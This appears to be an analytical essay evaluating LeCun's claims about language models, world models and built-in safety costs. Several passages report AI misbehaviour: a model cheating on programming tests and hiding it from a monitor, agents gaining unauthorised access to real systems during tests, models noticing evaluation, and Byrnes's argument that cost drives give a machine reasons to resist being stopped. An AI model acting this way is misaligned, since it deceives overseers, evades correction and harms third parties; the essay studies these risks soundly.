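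The experiment refutes the idea that predicting tokens can teach a network only surface patterns. It is weaker evidence about learning the physical world, because a list of Othello moves fully determines the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues also showed, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), that the world models networks learn can be patchy. They trained networks on the turns taken by New York taxis. The networks nearly always produced legal turns, but their outputs implied a street map with impossible streets, and they often failed when forced to take detours.

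LeCun had said that existing systems manage only System 1, Kahneman's name for fast thinking, and lack the slower System 2. Zhang Ya-Qin, the Tsinghua professor who questioned Tegmark after his talk, disagreed. He had worked on self-driving cars, and he expected AI to achieve System 2 in the foreseeable future. He thought System 1 was "actually the hardest", because experienced drivers rely on instincts that nobody knows how to write down.

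The order of events has favoured Zhang. Machines now do research mathematics, while LeCun asks in his 2026 slides where his domestic robot is. He now cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa, which is close to what Zhang said. They would still disagree about the cause, which LeCun thinks is the lack of a world model.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, checked by machine

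According to the (1 − e)ⁿ argument, a long mathematical proof should be about the worst possible task for a language model, because one false step ruins it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 that draws on a large part of modern number theory. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked version. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, directed by one researcher.

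A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions and results already accepted. It catches a false step before later steps depend on it, and it makes failed attempts harmless. It doesn't find the proof or decide how to divide it up.

The gain is large even with LeCun's own numbers. With e = 0.01, a model that writes a 1,000-token proof in one go and starts again after each failure will need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million tokens. If the model instead proves ten lemmas, which are smaller results, of 100 tokens each, each lemma succeeds 37% of the time and takes 2.7 attempts on average. The checker keeps every success, so the whole proof takes about 2,700 tokens. The variety that Zhu Jun asked about helps here, because a model that always wrote the same thing would gain nothing from a second attempt.

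The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. The agents also had Wiles's proof to work from, so their achievement was staying accurate through a very long piece of work. Other results show that AI can also find proofs. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions written for a proof checker.

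### "No longer pure LLMs"

LeCun has a reply to this. In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he discussed systems in which a language model produces many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He called these "no longer pure LLMs", because they search, which a pure language model doesn't do. He added that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so the system can grade its own programs and proofs. For most other questions people have to grade the answers, and there are always unusual questions that nobody trained the system to answer.

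In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun also said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that LeCun's main objection during the same visit was that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

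LeCun was partly right in 2023. He told Zhu Jun that a system should optimise its output while in use, and engineers did have to add something to the plain chatbot of that year. Generating many candidates and keeping the best is a crude way of optimising output. But he also said that engineers could not fix the errors while keeping autoregressive generation, and they have kept it, since the candidates still come from a model that writes one token at a time. DeepSeek's model fits his distinction even less well, because it corrects itself within a single stream of text and needs no second network to choose an answer. Tegmark was closer on this point in Beijing, where he said that people were already putting "loops around large language models" to make up for what they lacked.

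LeCun has a better case on the physical world. Household robots remain far behind a ten-year-old, and at ETH Zurich he pointed out that robotaxis depend on heavy engineering and many sensors. But this is a different claim from the one he made in 2023. A model that is bad at guiding a robot to clear a dinner table can still be the best available tool for writing software. His own approach can't yet handle such chores either, as V-JEPA 2's mixed results with cups and boxes show.

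### The forecast with eighteen months left

The five years end in June 2028, so the forecast hasn't yet failed, but only an extraordinary reversal could now make it come true. More than a billion people use language models, and at ETH Zurich LeCun spoke of "very powerful AI techniques that everybody is using". Even if JEPA proved the better route to intelligent machines, people would have no reason to give up language models that work.

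His recent statements are about whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence, rather than whether they can be fixed or will be abandoned. In *EP20*, a podcast interview from December 2025, he said that the hardest part was reaching the intelligence of a dog. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in July he called language models useful but not a route to real intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet on human-level language models "complete BS". He was also cautious about his own approach, saying that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

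That seems inconsistent with a May 2026 report by the Chinese technology site 36Kr that LeCun had made a new and bolder five-year forecast for JEPA. The report's source is an interview with the investor Jacob Effron, Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026). Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a machine-made summary, reports that he predicted "world domination" within five years, but also that he recalled that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, used to joke about the same goal. LeCun was probably joking too. His more serious predictions in the interview were that AMI Labs would demonstrate world models for robots, factories and health care within 12 to 18 months, and that the industry would recognise the shift away from language models by early 2027.

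## Would built-in costs make such a machine safe, as LeCun told Zhu Jun?

LeCun told the conference that there was "no way" to ensure that the output of language models, which he wanted to replace, was safe. In the machine he proposed, engineers could include safety limits among the costs. According to PingWest's captions, he said they could "guarantee" that the system would satisfy those limits, and that well-designed costs would make it "subservient to humans".

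Zhu Jun, citing an unnamed commenter, asked whether the cost module might fail to work as specified. LeCun replied that designing the costs would be not trivial but "fairly straightforward". Engineers would have to train some of them. People would rate many of the system's outputs, and a network would learn to predict the ratings. The planner could then follow that network's gradient towards outputs that people would rate well. LeCun said a mistake in the costs would not let the machine escape and take over, because engineers would have many ways to get them right before deployment. Zhu agreed and moved on to his question about logic.

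The intrinsic cost is meant to be fixed, so engineers would have to freeze any network they trained for it, along with anything the network had learned wrongly.

When Zhu asked about the coming debate in Toronto, LeCun said his side would not deny that there were risks. He said careful engineering could "easily" mitigate or suppress them, but a minute later he said the engineering would "not be easy". He seems to have meant that the work would be long and difficult but faced no fundamental obstacle.

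### A limit at 3

The one-number planning example shows what a built-in cost can guarantee. There, the machine tried to bring its final state x as close as possible to 4. Suppose that anything above 3 is dangerous, and that engineers add a safety cost with weight w:

C(x) = (x − 4)² + w · max(0, x − 3)²

Above 3, the slope of this cost is 2(x − 4) + 2w(x − 3). The best plan is where the slope is zero, which gives

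x = (4 + 3w) / (1 + w)

The machine stops at 3.5 with w = 1, at 3.1 with w = 9 and at 3.01 with w = 99. No finite weight brings it down to the limit of 3, because the safety cost has zero slope there, while the task cost still falls as the machine goes higher.

A penalty with a sharp corner, w · max(0, x − 3), does better. The task's pull at the limit is 2, so any weight of 2 or more stops the machine at exactly 3. But the necessary weight depends on the task. If the target were 40, the pull would be 74, and with a weight of 2 the machine would go to 39. Engineers would have to know in advance how strongly every future task would pull the machine past the limit.

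A hard constraint avoids this by forbidding the planner to consider any plan with x above 3, whatever the target. Control engineers routinely use such constraints, and LeCun's machine could too. This comes closest to the guarantee he promised, but it applies only to the world model's prediction. If the model predicts 3 and the real machine moves 10% further, it ends up at 3.3. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 10% can set the limit at 2.7 to keep the machine below 3. They can measure such an error for the speed of a robot arm, but nobody knows how to measure it for a rule against harming people.

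### Planners find the errors

Errors in a learned cost do more damage than their average size suggests, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and a network estimates these costs with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares ten plans, the lowest estimate will be about 8.5 on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 6.8, and with a million about 5.1. The chosen plan's true cost is still 10, so comparing more plans only increases the planner's error about the plan it chooses.

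LeCun had met this problem in his 2019 work with Mikael Henaff and Alfredo Canziani, which he mentioned in the keynote as an early example of planning with a learned model. They trained a world model on recordings of motorway traffic and used it to train a driving policy. The policy could lower its predicted cost by steering into situations where the model's predictions were wrong, so they added a second cost for the model's uncertainty. This kept the policy close to the kind of driving in the recordings.

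In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested something close to the procedure LeCun described to Zhu. They used a large network as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller networks to predict its ratings. They generated many answers and kept the one that a smaller network rated highest. As they searched through more answers, the large network's rating of the chosen answer rose and then fell.

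Adding a cost for bad behaviour doesn't necessarily help. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a language model for passing programming tests, and it learned to pass some of them without solving the problem. When they penalised it whenever a second model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. That model was optimised during training, whereas LeCun's machine would optimise while in use, but in both cases the optimiser can benefit from any difference between the cost and what people intended it to measure.

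World models have the same weakness. Gradient-based planners tend to reach action sequences unlike those in the training data, where the model predicts badly. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Parthasarathy and colleagues improved planning by also training the model on such sequences. The H-JEPA experiments of October 2026 point to another problem. One network learned to represent the room but not the robot, and a safety cost can't penalise harm to something the encoder has left out.

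### Byrnes's critique

A month before the keynote, Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to design such cost functions, published the most detailed critique of the module, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He accepts that a machine of this kind might be made safe, but argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost and that LeCun's few suggestions would probably produce a machine motivated to escape human control.

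Three of the drives LeCun suggests in his paper conflict directly with human control: hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. A capable planner with a built-in cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure people can't deny it power, whether by charming them or by securing its own supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. Treating the machine well would not be enough either. Kind treatment works on most people because they have other motives, such as friendship, which someone would have to build into the machine.

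In his paper, LeCun suggests some social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant, but he doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes proposed a method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze it inside the cost module. This is very close to the method LeCun described to Zhu a month later.

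Byrnes points out that such a network might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine. The example illustrates the problem of generalisation (how a network behaves on inputs unlike those it learned from) and isn't a prediction. The problem arises both when the frozen network scores situations that no human rater saw and when the critic estimates the future intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the machine has tried.

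In both cases the machine's own search makes the problem worse. Byrnes imagines a robot that gets a good score from films of happy people and starts making its own. While editing, it discovers that certain odd textures raise the score enormously. If people try to stop the films, it has a reason to resist. A machine able to invent new technology would likewise have a vast range of possible plans, and would favour those that the critic wrongly rates as excellent. A penalty for unfamiliar plans, like the one Henaff and colleagues used, might help, but Byrnes expects that the obvious versions would also stop the machine from learning and doing original research.

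He also objects to leaving the problem until later. If researchers solve everything else first, they may publish how to build capable machines that are indifferent to people before anyone knows how to build friendly ones.

### Replies and a modified design

One commenter replied that the cost module would receive the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first generalisation problem, but people would then have to rate lists of numbers that they can't read. The representations would also change as the machine learned, while the frozen cost module would still score them in the old way.

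Roman Leventov suggested slowing the world model's learning so that the cost module, and people's understanding of the machine, could keep up. He thought the higher levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. He later proposed training the machine on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" built from a language model. LeCun's planner would then depend on the kind of system LeCun called uncontrollable for its good behaviour.

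Another commenter pointed out that a machine could lower its cost by arranging not to see the results of its actions. Someone else suggested that a better target than visible happiness would be how people today would judge an outcome if they were well informed and nobody was manipulating them. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's suggestions were easy to improve on, but he knew of no proposal, including his own, that gave a strong reason to expect a safe result.

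He did see one advantage in the design, which is that engineers would know which part of the machine was the world model and which was the critic, and could intervene in each separately. He also thought the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost might take only hundreds or low thousands of lines to write out, though nobody knows what those lines are. If so, the problem could be solvable, as LeCun said, but less straightforward than he claimed.

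In April 2025 Byrnes made a similar criticism of "The Era of Experience", in which David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed agents that learn mainly from their own actions. That December he called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, a LessWrong post, complains that LeCun has not responded to such criticism. But it misreads a passage from LeCun's paper as an admission that nobody can specify the cost. The passage describes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the reward.

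### The turbojet in 1930

LeCun also told Zhu that the question was premature. If someone had asked an aeronautical engineer in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, the engineer would have asked what a turbojet was. Nobody has designed a superintelligent machine, so in LeCun's view nobody can yet say that one can't be made safe.

LeCun's choice of 1930 is awkward because Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied for his turbojet patent that January. Whittle didn't run an engine until 1937, but before then, engineers could ask whether any metal would survive the heat and stress inside the turbine. People can discuss what might go wrong with a machine once there is a design on paper, and LeCun had published a design for his.

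If LeCun was right that it was too early to say superintelligent machines can't be made safe, it was also too early for him to be "pretty sure" that they will be.

The analogy is more persuasive about progress. Early jet engines wore out within hours, and airliners now cross oceans on only two engines. Engineers achieved this by running engines until they broke and by investigating crashes, which was possible because each failure was limited and left them free to build a better version. The comparison therefore depends on LeCun's claim that one mistake would not be fatal. That claim is plausible for early, weak machines, but harder to accept for a machine that can tell when engineers are testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

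### The debate in Toronto

The Munk Debate on 22 June 2023 was on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, saying that people might misuse very capable systems or lose control of them, and that even a modest chance of extinction deserved attention. LeCun repeated his case for machines with built-in objectives and said people would not deploy systems they couldn't make safe. His partner, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, called the scenarios speculative and worried that they distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

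Support for the motion fell from about 67% before the debate to about 64% after it. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes. The result is little help in judging what LeCun had told Zhu, since someone who thinks the risk is real but fixable could have voted either way.

### From "easily mitigated" to "zero concerns"

LeCun's public language was already harsher than his answer in Beijing. Within a week of the keynote, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

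LeCun was still defending the design in August 2025. After Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving machines something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea. He wanted to hardwire AI systems so that they could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, alongside simpler rules such as not running people over. "Subject to" suggests that the guardrails are constraints rather than weighted costs, and constraints would deal with the overshoot in the example above. But nobody has yet shown how to write empathy as a constraint or a cost.

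By 2026 he was also more relaxed about language models than in 2023, when he told Zhu that if superintelligent systems were going to be autoregressive language models, "then of course we should be scared". In May, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quoted him calling fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and reported that he worried about how those fears affect teenagers' mental health. In Seoul in October, 박 reports, he said that engineers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. He also argued that no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in many separate areas.

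Earlier that month, he had said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents in which AI agents had attacked real computer systems. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the agents had done exactly what people asked, but in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them.

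Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

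A leaky sandbox explains another incident less well, because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Tighter containment would probably have prevented this too, and the institute no longer allows such access as standard. But containment restrains a system from outside, and LeCun had promised Zhu that the machine's own objectives would keep it safe.

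LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people asked is also less reassuring than he intended. In September, Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted Hinton making much the same point, that the systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them. But Hinton drew the opposite conclusion, that a system might pursue harmful subgoals even if nobody intended harm. Byrnes's hungry robot is an example.

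Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), evaluators at METR, examined the risk from today's language models more directly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of their training or the safeguards around them. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

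That supports LeCun's view that current models are not capable enough to take over. It gives much less support to his newer confidence that engineers can control them. The protection METR describes will also weaken as the models improve.
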